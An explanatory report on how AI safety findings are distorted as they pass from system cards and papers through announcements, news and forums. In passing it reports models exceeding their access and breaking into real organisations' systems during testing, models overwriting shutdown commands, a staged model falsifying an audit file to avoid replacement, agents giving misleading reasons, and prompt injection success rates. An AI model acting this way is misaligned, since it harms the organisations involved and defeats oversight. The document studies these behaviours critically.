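# How online communities form beliefs about AI risk from secondhand research claims

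## What safety research reports, and how it reaches people who do not read it

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Technology companies, government institutes and university groups publish the findings, mostly in long technical documents. Few people with a view on AI's dangers have opened one, and most know the findings from headlines, screenshots or forum comments. In this report, a safety result is a finding about how an AI system behaves or what it can do, as originally published. A secondhand claim is a statement about a safety result that comes from someone who did not produce the result, or that reaches a reader who has not seen the original. Distortion is a change in cause, certainty, scope or emotional weight between the result and the claim. It can make a result sound more alarming than it is or make a serious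 result sound trivial.

### The dangers that "AI risk" covers

"AI risk" covers dangers that have little in common apart from the technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, sorts them into three groups. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions are unintended failures, ranging from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Systemic risks come from widespread use, such as lost jobs or a weakening of people's own judgement. People who argue online about whether AI risk is real may be thinking of different dangers.

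The evidence is also stronger for some risks than for others. AI-assisted fraud already has victims, while loss of control is a hypothesis based on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: systems able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the access to do so. They judged, from evidence up to December 2025, that existing systems lacked the abilities, and found that experts disagreed about whether outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. By September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what people intended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 puts that risk at "low rather than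 very low" and gives recent incidents in security testing as the reason.

### What a result can support

A capability test shows whether a model can do something. Suppose a laboratory gives a model a copy of an outdated web server, tells it to break in, and the model succeeds in 7 of 20 attempts. The result shows that the model has the skill, with those tools and against that server, but not whether it would ever attack a server without being told to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, makes the general point that success at a task reveals little about when a system will attempt it, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment would permit the harm.

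*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) uses the term propensity for a model's behavioural tendencies, as opposed to its abilities. Researchers often look for evidence of propensity with a test scenario, an artificial situation built to see whether a model will misbehave. Suppose researchers put a model in charge of a fictional warehouse's stock records, tell it that the managers will replace it if an audit finds a shortfall, and leave the audit file open to editing. In 12 of 100 runs, the model alters the file. Nobody told it to, so the researchers have found a real tendency under that pressure. But the 12 percent is not an estimate of how often such models falsify records in use, because the researchers chose the threat and left the file unlocked, and they do not know how often both conditions would occur together in a working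 warehouse.

Some tests are further from real use than this, because the model only answers questions about a situation and never acts in it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare two inputs. In the questionnaire version, the model is told in a few paragraphs that its company will retire it tomorrow, and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. In the working version, the model receives a stream of office documents and messages, including lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and a cheerful email about a software upgrade, and would have to work out that the upgrade means its replacement. They argue that answers to the first are unlikely to represent behaviour in the second, though they acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open.

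An incident is harm or misbehaviour in actual use. For example, a travel company's booking assistant might cancel 40 customers' reservations while clearing an error message, then report the job as finished. An incident proves that the behaviour can happen outside a contrived laboratory setting. By itself, it doesn't show how often the behaviour happens, because that also depends on how many bookings the assistant handled without trouble. The cause is seldom clear until somebody investigates.

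There is as much reason to avoid reading too little into a result as too much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. "It was only a test" is a fair reply to someone who treats a test scenario as a measure of how often a behaviour occurs, but it is a poor reason to suppose that the behaviour will not occur.

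A real case can belong to more than one kind. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were taking a capability test that involved finding secret information on a practice network. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection live, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The capability test therefore became an incident, and it also yielded some evidence of propensity,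 because older models continued after gathering signs that they were on the open internet, while the newest one involved stopped.

News outlets worded the story differently from the start. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) mentioned the testing in its headline. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) ended its headline with "on their own", which is accurate if it means that no person steered the attack, but readers could wrongly take it to mean that the models had a purpose of their own. Anthropic denied that they did, and ABC News quoted the denial further down. The denial comes from an interested party, but so does the whole disclosure. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) repeated a figure that could instead lead readers to underestimate the problem, which was that the incidents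 involved six runs out of 141,006. That is about 0.004 percent, but it is a meaningful rate of misbehaviour only if one knows how many of the other runs had a live connection.

### The system card

Many results first appear in a system card, the report a laboratory publishes with a model to describe how it was tested and what the tests found. The system card grew out of the model card, a shorter document about a single model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the grounds that risk arises in the whole system of data, model and product. In a set of 100 model cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found technical categories present more than 90 percent of the time, but safety-critical ones often less than half the time.

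Full coverage creates the opposite difficulty, because it presents different kinds of results together. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, which has more than 200 pages, contains all three kinds: capability tests in biology and computer security, tens of thousands of transcripts from artificial situations, and findings from the company's own use of the model. In that use, monitoring caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs checked. Anthropic also admits that outside evaluators, not its own tests, had caught several recent cases.

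People could cite the same card to claim that Fable 5.1 falls for more than half of prompt injection attacks or that it hardly ever does. Prompt injection hides instructions in the material a model reads to take over its behaviour. On coding tasks, without an extra layer of protection, an automated attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 9.26 percent of attempts. A stronger attacker, tuned on the same tasks it was to attack, succeeded in 56.87 percent, and the extra protection reduced that to 12.80 percent. Every success behind the 56.87 percent figure was against an older model, to which Fable 5.1's safety filters had passed the request. On tasks that involve clicking around a computer screen, the first kind of attacker succeeded in 0.07 percent of attempts.

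### The route from document to belief

Researchers or their employer usually announce a result from a paper or system card in a press release, blog post or social media thread. News reports draw on the announcement, social posts draw on the news reports, and forum threads form around any of these. Each step shortens the text and addresses a new audience. People who come to believe a claim this way often do not recall where it came from. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to automating research work, warns that people often read public posts about a paper without reading the paper, so a missing caveat can shape how they see the work. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) finds that specialists in language AI get little support in dealing with journalists.

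Research claims don't always pass through an announcement and the press before they reach a forum. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its system card was 319 pages long. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) covered the model's lead over its competitors and the safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model. The Hacker News thread *System Card* linked directly to the document, and a commenter quoted a passage about limits, invisible to the user, on the model's help with building rival AI models. On the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* discussed the card at length but left out whatever had changed little, noting that a document that long makes some skipping necessary. People who followed the release in these three places learned about different parts of it.

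The places also attract different readers. Researchers, company staff, journalists and critics post short public messages on X (formerly Twitter). *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes two camps that argue there, one concerned with the present harms of AI and the other with threats to human existence. Reddit has thousands of separate forums with their own rules, and *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) notes that newcomers without technical training turn to it because it is easy to take part. For *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums on AI danger and found people describing their own fears and habits. Research news is not the main use of these forums. Dependence on chatbots was the largest theme in their breakdown, at about 15 percent of the posts, while existential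 and related worries made up about 12 percent.

Hacker News, run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, draws programmers and founders, many of whom can judge a technical document and some of whom will open it. LessWrong grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote early on about the dangers of AI, and its posts assume much more knowledge. Its post on the September card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, assumes some familiarity with system cards. LessWrong's users read closely, but they risk thinking alike. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that the wider AI safety community shares a jargon, relies on trust and reputation, and may drift towards a single way of thinking. These descriptions of the forums are rough, because Zhu and colleagues had no demographic data on Reddit's users, and votes decide much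 of what any forum's readers see.

### When a reader can rely on the chain

Relying on other people's word is normal offline as well as online. Hardly anyone has checked the distance to the sun or the safety of a vaccine, and a person who refused to believe anything secondhand would know very little. Philosophers call this testimony and disagree about what justifies believing it. David Hume thought hearers need evidence from experience that such reports tend to be true, while Thomas Reid thought they may trust a report unless they have a reason to doubt it. On either view, a forum reader can be justified in believing a stranger's account of a system card. A careful specialist's account may even serve a lay reader better than the 319-page original.

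A result stays accurate as it is passed along only if the retellings keep the details its meaning depends on. For the invented warehouse test, "a model altered an audit file in 12 of 100 staged runs" is short and keeps nearly everything. "AI caught falsifying company records" omits the staging, so it presents a test scenario as a real incident. "Researchers told an AI to cheat and it did" keeps the staging but adds an instruction that the researchers never gave, which hides the finding that the model acted without being told to. All three would fit in a social media post, so brevity alone does not explain the errors.

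### No single expert view to pass on

When experts agree, people can rely on any competent one, but experts disagree about AI risk. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and received 111 responses. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The responses fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, tended to think that "we can always just turn off our AIs", and wanted highly capable systems sooner. The other saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent, expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation, and wanted more caution.

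About 78 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent of respondents agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of the sample held both opinions. A post that quotes only one of these figures is accurate but misleading.

Field also found that many respondents did not know the field's basic ideas. For instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, 63 percent had never heard the term or had only heard it. The abstract states that only 21 percent "had heard of" it, but in the body of the paper 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well, so the result was slightly misstated before any journalist saw the work. Field suggests that scepticism may owe more to unfamiliarity than to disagreement.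 The data are consistent with this but do not establish it, because the correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks was weak, at 0.23, and reading a short text on AI risk changed opinions little or not at all. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning. The percentages should not be taken as representative of the profession, since only one in ten emails received a reply and most of the few safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. The split itself is easier to believe, because Bengio and colleagues also report one. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks the public arguments of different speakers into their steps, likewise records both the charge that complacency delays safety work and the charge that talk of extinction stems from anxiety about status.

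Very little research traces AI safety papers all the way from publication to people's beliefs. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) observes that studies of AI in the news mostly map general themes and sentiment. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) compares several channels of public discourse, but its subject is the use of language models in health. Zhu and colleagues studied what forum users wrote without tracing it back to any published result. The best measurements of much of what happens between a paper and its readers come from medicine, psychology and research on other risks, and it is uncertain how far they apply to AI safety. People who use AI can compare what they hear about it with their own experience, but they encounter almost none of the conditions under which laboratories test a model for dangerous behaviour.

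## What the paper and its announcement add before the press is involved

Studies of health news have found that when a story oversells research, the overselling often starts in a press release that the scientists approved, although readers tend to blame the journalist.

### Press releases in health research

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories. They checked whether the releases and stories gave readers stronger advice than the articles did, claimed cause where the study had found only a correlation, or drew conclusions about people from a study of animals, cells or simulations. For example, if an article reported that drinking wine was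 associated with cancer and the release stated that wine increases the risk of cancer, the release counted as exaggerated. The table gives the share exaggerated in each way, counting only the releases and stories to which that test applied.

| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that had it | News that had it when the release did | News that had it when the release did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
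| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Cause | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Relevance to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds ratios are easy to misread. For causal claims, there were about 4.3 exaggerated stories for every accurate one when the press release was exaggerated, and about 0.22 when it was not. The odds of exaggeration were therefore 20 times higher, but the share of exaggerated stories was only four to five times higher.

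The study does not prove that the releases caused the errors, since journalists and press officers could have misread the same article independently. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015 in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*. The link between exaggeration in releases and in news held for claims about cause and relevance to humans, but it disappeared for advice. They suspect this was because of how advice was coded. A release that reported a health benefit of chocolate and sensibly warned readers not to eat too much of it would have counted as exaggerated if the article lacked the warning. The 2014 study's figures on advice therefore deserve less weight than its figures on cause and relevance to humans.

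Neither study found that exaggerated releases got significantly more coverage, although Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get into the news. Press officers and scientists usually write releases together, and Sumner and colleagues hold the scientists mostly responsible for the exaggeration. In a small survey, some scientists admitted that their own releases were exaggerated.

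Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested whether better press releases would produce better news. Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases before publication, and they chose at random which kind of change to suggest for each. They suggested a headline and main claim that matched the evidence, a sentence on whether the study could show cause, both of these, or, for the control group, an irrelevant synonym such as "drink" for "beverage". Matching the evidence meant using "may" or "linked to" for a correlation and stating cause plainly for an experiment, so needless caution also counted as a mismatch.

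News headlines matched the evidence in 56 percent of cases where the team had set out to improve the claims and in 52 percent of the others. The effect is small, but the trial had little chance of finding a large one because press offices could refuse the suggestions and many had already begun to write more carefully on their own. Release headlines matched the evidence 76 percent of the time in the groups with suggestions and 70 percent in the groups without. When the team instead compared releases by their actual content, news headlines matched the evidence 60 percent of the time if the release headline did and 32 percent if it did not. That comparison was not randomized, so it is again only a correlation.

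The same kind of comparison for caveats offers the clearest lesson for anyone writing an announcement, because journalists almost never added a caveat that the release lacked. Only about 20 percent of news stories explained whether the study could show cause when the release had done so, and fewer than 1 percent did when it had not. Careful wording did not detectably reduce news coverage.

All of this evidence comes from health research, so the percentages can't be treated as rates for AI laboratories. The closest parallel to a mouse study is probably a test scenario. Both can reveal something real, but an announcement misstates the finding if it applies it to a setting the researchers did not study.

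### Promotional language in machine learning papers

A press release can accurately report a paper that already overstates its findings. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, estimated that 40 percent of 168 peer-reviewed health papers based on correlations made causal claims. Comparing press releases only with the papers they describe would miss these overstatements.

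In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) searched the abstracts of papers from NeurIPS, machine learning's flagship conference, for words on an existing list of sensational terms, such as claims of novelty, scale and importance. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, which is about one extra word in a 150-word abstract. They ran the same count on machine learning papers posted to arXiv, a site where researchers share papers before review, on arXiv papers in other subjects, and on the medical database PubMed. The rate in the other arXiv subjects rose more slowly, so a general fashion in scientific writing cannot explain the whole increase. The gap widened faster after 2022, when AI writing assistants became common. Rangarajan and Krishnan think the assistants may amplify hype, but their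 only evidence is the timing.

Counting how often a word appears does not show whether the papers that used it were right to do so. Terms for novelty and scale grew most, and machine learning did produce many new and very large systems in those years. The field's use of hedging (words that soften a claim) also did not clearly diverge from that of other subjects. The study covers only abstracts and does not separate safety research from the rest, so it is evidence about the habits of the wider field in which safety researchers publish.

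### What "deceive" and "scheme" add to a result

In safety research, an ordinary verb can strengthen a claim more than an adjective. "The model gave a false answer" describes an output, while "the model deceived the user" normally implies that the model had the right answer and tried to make the user believe the wrong one. "Wants" implies a goal that should show up in other situations. "Scheming", which researchers define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, implies a plan and an effort to hide it.

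An experiment in *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) shows how much depends on the definition. In a simulated office, AI agents divide up work for four employees. Alice and Carol have each told a colleague in confidence that they refuse to work with Bob, who has harassed them, but one of them has to. Their agents can read these messages and have instructions to keep private matters private, but another agent keeps asking them for concrete reasons. Of 140 agents running on open-weight models, which anyone can download, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Of those, 107 gave a false reason or presented some other true fact as the real reason, though nobody had told them to mislead anyone.

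Taraz and colleagues call this deception, but they define the word by behaviour and make no claim about intent. If someone posted that "AI agents lie to colleagues 79 percent of the time", the number would come from the paper (107 out of 135), but they would be counting misleading truths as lies and treating a test scenario as ordinary office life. It would be just as wrong to say that the researchers left the agents no choice but to lie, because an agent could accept Bob or refuse to explain itself.

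Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI scheming uses words for mental states too freely. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Excitement about the ape research ended after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded the sessions with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

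Summerfield and colleagues argue that work on scheming leans on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in mental terms that the experiments do not justify. The best-known anecdote they discuss comes from the system card for GPT-4, an OpenAI model. It reports that the model tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and posed as a blind person to get help. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing, which the model could not do. They say both academics and journalists have left out these details.

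On control conditions, they discuss an experiment in which models were told to shut down partway through a series of maths problems, and some overwrote the shutdown command. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better might waver in much the same way, and people wouldn't consider that a threat to humanity. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) describes a later investigation that traced much of the behaviour in a shutdown experiment of this kind to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task.

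*Lessons from a Chimp* does not claim that scheming is impossible, and it concedes that its comparison with apes fails in one respect, because AI models are improving fast. It was also written before the 2026 incidents in which models broke into real companies' systems. Those incidents weaken the complaint that the evidence comes only from contrived stories. They do less to settle the dispute over vocabulary. The models were already carrying out an attack they had been assigned, and saying that they "wanted" something would still be a guess about why they went further than anyone intended.

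Defenders of mental words reply that using them helps predict behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do next by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes this as "often pragmatically helpful" for language models. In the simulated office, someone who assumes that Alice's agent wants to keep her away from Bob can expect it to look for another excuse if the first one fails, while someone who knows only that it produced a false sentence about scheduling has no reason to expect that. The paper adds that worrying about deception makes little sense without beliefs, since a system that has none can be wrong but cannot really mislead.

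Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly, which reveals little about what the actor would do off stage. But the comparison also supports the other side. If a model plays the same helpful assistant in nearly every conversation, the assistant's apparent goals matter to users, whatever produces the role. Both sides need to establish how widely the predictions hold. An agent that avoids Bob only because of the messages in front of it should stop when the messages change. If it kept avoiding him across many different settings, the word "wants" would be much easier to defend.

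Gupta and colleagues propose a compromise. They distinguish evidence of what a model does, what effects its behaviour has, and why the behaviour occurs. They find that readers often take a word like "deception" as a claim about why a model behaves as it does when the study supports only a claim about what it does. They would keep such words as long as each study defines them in terms of what others can observe. They also take seriously the objection that demands for more evidence once delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels. They reply that evidence about behaviour alone can justify monitoring or public disclosure, but that this is no reason to describe an uncertain finding as settled.

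It is less clear that wording changes what the public believes. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed people in the United States before and after they read about AI. In the human-like version of one text, readers were told that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do". Another version referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them". Among 718 readers of such texts, human-like wording made little or no difference to views on loss of control, safety testing or AI's effect on society. Another 97 people, who read articles warning of catastrophe, became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing.

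This is direct evidence about AI, and it counts against the idea that a few human-like verbs are enough to frighten people. However, the 718 people had read neutral explanatory articles, where replacing "think" leaves the content much the same. In the announcement of a safety result, "the model deceived its user" may be the finding itself. A single reading session also cannot show the effects of years of exposure.

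*NLP Meets the World* advises language researchers on speaking to journalists. It recommends that they explain what words such as "reason" or "predict" mean in their field, use plainer terms where possible, and describe the benchmark behind a claim. If a journalist uses a mental term, the researcher can acknowledge that it is a natural shorthand and then explain what the system cannot do. The paper also advises researchers to set realistic expectations, because earlier AI booms ended in sharp funding cuts, and to be frank about ethical failures, including what the researchers should have done instead. This advice is adapted from general guides to science communication, not based on experiments. If the findings of Hou and colleagues carry over, describing the benchmark will help readers more than replacing a verb.

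### Why AI announcements are harder to check

Sumner and colleagues could measure exaggeration because every press release they studied was based on a peer-reviewed article. Safety results often have no such baseline. Summerfield and colleagues note that much of the research on scheming appears in blog posts or social media threads, and that as far as they could tell in mid-2025, none of the main studies they had presented as evidence for scheming had gone through formal peer review. If a blog post is the only account of a result, readers can't compare it with a more careful one. Some authors include their own warnings. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, opened a widely cited post by warning that the analysis was less rigorous than in its published papers, but such a warning does not stop other people from citing the work as more conclusive than it is.

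Peer review would not solve every problem, as the health papers with unsupported causal claims show, and it is slow in a field where models improve every few months. Summerfield and colleagues accept that researchers should sometimes publish early but think the field has gone too far towards speed.

AI companies also report on their own products. A university may gain prestige from an exaggerated finding about a drug, but it usually does not sell the drug. An AI company can test its own model, write the system card and the announcement, and release both on the day it starts selling access. It has a reason to play down faults that would put customers off, and it may also have one to exaggerate abilities that make the model look powerful, which is why some critics dismiss warnings as marketing. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has done either. In the TaskRabbit case, for example,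 the prompts and the transcript are not public, so nobody else can check how much the researcher had hinted.

The length of system cards gives announcement writers even more influence. A 400-word launch-day thread on the 319-page Fable 5 card would have little more than one word per page. Such a thread can mislead without a false sentence, for example by quoting only the highest or only the lowest of a card's prompt injection rates. If AI reporters behave like the health reporters in the British trial, few will add a condition that the announcement left out. They may do better because the full card is available the same day, but only if they have time to read it before they publish.

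## What news reports and social posts change

Journalists and people on social media put a result into their own words. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) measured four ways the new wording can differ from the paper's: causation (whether one thing is said to cause another), certainty (how sure the claim sounds), generality (the range of cases it covers) and sensationalism (how far the wording is meant to provoke curiosity or emotion).

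A paper might report, "Among twelve chatbots at a simulated help desk, those with longer training were possibly more likely to hide their own mistakes." The table shows this invented sentence with one change at a time.

| Kind of change | The sentence afterwards |
|---|---|
| Cause | Among twelve chatbots at a simulated help desk, longer training possibly made them more likely to hide their own mistakes. |
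| Certainty | Among twelve chatbots at a simulated help desk, those with longer training were more likely to hide their own mistakes. |
| Generality | AI systems with longer training are possibly more likely to hide their own mistakes. |
| Sensationalism | Among twelve chatbots at a simulated help desk, those with longer training were possibly more likely to stage a chilling cover-up. |

These versions are all more alarming than the original, but each kind of change can also make a claim less alarming. The sentence "a chatbot may have fumbled a few forms," for example, would narrow the claim and make light of it, and readers would not learn that any chatbot had hidden anything.

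### How often the wording changes

Wührl and colleagues studied 837 pairs of sentences, each matching a finding from a paper with a report of that finding in science news (515 pairs) or on Twitter (322). The papers came from medicine, psychology, biology and computer science, so this is evidence about science reporting in general, and AI safety is at most a small part of it.

Online workers with a degree in the relevant field or a related one labelled the sentences. They marked whether each sentence stated a causal link, stated a correlation, denied any link or mentioned none, and they rated its certainty on a four-point scale. They compared the generality of the two sentences directly. To measure sensationalism, they picked the most and least sensational of four sentences without knowing which came from papers.

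The causal relation changed in 54 percent of pairs and the level of certainty in 60 percent. The report was more general than the paper in 49 percent, although the study's breakdown by outlet implies about 52 percent. These figures include changes towards caution, so they don't show that most science news is exaggerated. The next table shows the direction of the changes.

| Change from paper to report | News | Tweets | Computer science (news and tweets) |
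|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger causal claim | 14.2% | 12.4% | 18.5% |
| More certain | 33.0% | 32.9% | 43.5% |
| More general | 42.5% | 67.4% | 42.9% |
| Less general | 28.5% | 16.5% | 30.4% |
| More sensational | 39.6% | 50.6% | 39.9% |

A causal claim counts as stronger here if the report stated a cause where the paper gave only a correlation or said there was no link. That happened in about one pair in seven, so most of the 54 percent are other changes, including weaker causal claims and reports that mention no relation at all. Certainty rose in 33 percent of pairs, so it fell in about 27 percent.

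Computer science is the closest of the four fields to AI safety. Reports of its findings sounded more certain than the paper in 43.5 percent of pairs, compared with about 30 percent in the other fields. They also strengthened causal claims more often, but generalised less. But these results come from 168 pairs across the whole of computer science, all from before ChatGPT.

The workers also disagreed a great deal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored about 0.2 for cause, certainty and generality. The lowest score, 0.15, was for certainty in computer science, which is also where the rise in certainty looks largest. This disagreement can make a finding seem to have changed when it hasn't. If a journalist rephrases a finding without making it sound any more or less sure, but the workers happen to rate the original "somewhat certain" and the new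 version "certain", the pair counts as changed. Wührl and colleagues reduced the problem by combining several workers' labels and giving more weight to the reliable ones, but the 54 and 60 percent are probably still too high for the pairs they studied. Those figures also don't describe all coverage, because the sample left out reports that were nearly identical to the paper and reports that matched it poorly.

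Random errors should push about as many labels up as down. Certainty rose in 33 percent of cases and fell in 27 percent, so errors could account for much of that pattern. Errors can't easily explain why tweets were more general than the paper four times as often as they were less general. That is the study's most reliable result, and it matters for AI safety because the meaning of a test scenario depends so much on its limits.

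Wührl and colleagues then trained language models to do the labelling and ran them on about 107,000 further pairs. According to the models' labels, most news reports kept the causal relation intact, while tweets often changed it and usually sounded more certain than the paper. The human labels had shown almost no difference between news and tweets on either point. Since the models were only moderately accurate, it is still unclear whether tweets misrepresent cause and certainty more than news reports do.

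### Bold abstracts and cautious limitations

The pairs came from a collection that Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022) built for *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*. In one example, a paper associated more dietary magnesium with a lower risk of stroke, heart failure, diabetes and death. Reuters reported that the findings suggested magnesium-rich foods "may have health benefits", which is vaguer and more cautious than the paper. A tweet about the paper read "#Magnesium saves lives".

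To see whether such changes follow a pattern, Wright and colleagues used language models to match 1.1 million pairs of findings from about 27,000 news stories and 12,000 papers, and to estimate how strong and how certain each version was. Journalists tended to tone down findings from a paper's abstract, contrary to the usual complaint that the press exaggerates. This may be because researchers already oversell their findings in abstracts, as the growth of promotional language in machine learning suggests. But journalists stated findings from the limitations section more strongly than the papers did.

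Journalists may be ignoring the limitations, but Wright and colleagues mention another possibility, that scientists write differently in different parts of a paper. Suppose an abstract reads "our method detects deception in language models" and the limitations section reads "the method may detect deception only in the models we tested". A journalist who writes "the method can often detect deception" has toned down the first sentence and overstated the second. The journalist may have understood both sentences and chosen a middle course. A critic could therefore use the same article to argue either that the press hypes AI research or that it plays the research down, depending on which part of the paper they compare it with.

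General news outlets departed further from the papers than science and technology outlets did. On Twitter, organisations' accounts stayed closest to the original findings. Verified accounts, whose owners' identity Twitter had checked, and accounts with many followers changed the findings more, so the posts most people saw were probably not the most faithful ones. Wright and colleagues scored similarity to the original, not accuracy, so a popular account could score lower for explaining a finding in plain words or adding a comment. They also included only tweets that linked to the paper, which leaves out the screenshots and unsourced summaries through which many people hear about AI safety. There is no strong reason to think that those would be more accurate.

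### Which dangers the news covers

Even accurate articles can give readers a lopsided picture if they keep returning to the same few dangers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out 12,385 articles that described harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories. The model's sorting agreed well with their own on a sample of 300 harms.

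Economic, social and environmental harm appeared in 44.6 percent of the South African articles and 25.1 percent of the Israeli ones. The category for AI systems' own failures and dangerous capabilities, where most safety results would belong, was never among the leading categories. Its share was highest in Israel and the United States, at about a fifth of articles in each.

Allaham and colleagues also compared the American articles by their outlets' political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Outlets rated right-biased covered deliberate misuse of AI in 43.1 percent of their articles, compared with 36.2 percent for left-biased outlets. Left-biased outlets more often covered economic, social and environmental harm, in 36.7 percent of their articles compared with 25.7 percent for right-biased outlets.

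The right-biased outlets also wrote more about discrimination and toxic content than the left-biased ones (36.1 percent against 24.9), but their examples were different. Right-biased outlets reported that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots might be skewed against conservatives. Left-biased outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software flagged her. Someone who complains online about "biased AI" could have either set of stories in mind.

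Left-biased and right-biased outlets each devoted about a fifth of their coverage to the topic of misinformation. Their articles on the safety of AI systems contained little partisan language but differed in focus. Left-biased outlets tended to describe the systems' limitations, such as ChatGPT's crude guardrails, while right-biased outlets focused on the possibility that powerful AI could escape control or wipe out humanity.

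Allaham and colleagues counted the subjects that articles covered and did not compare the articles with any original result, so these differences do not show that either side misreports research. The right-biased group had only about 460 articles. Coverage also does not shift steadily from left to right, since outlets rated right of centre gave more attention to economic and social harm than any other group. The sample excludes paywalled articles and ends two years before the incidents of 2026.

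### A hacking test in December 2026

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a capability test that shows several of these changes in current AI news. In the test, OpenAI's models had to break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had given the network stronger defences than in an earlier test and had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

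Three conditions limit how far this test applies to attacks on real companies. The institute had switched off the safeguards that restrict help with hacking in the public versions of the models. The network had automated protection, but no security team was watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped notice. According to the technical report, quoted by Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, a configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, though they still had no login details. Zorz lists further limits, including the network's small size and its lack of cloud services and real users.

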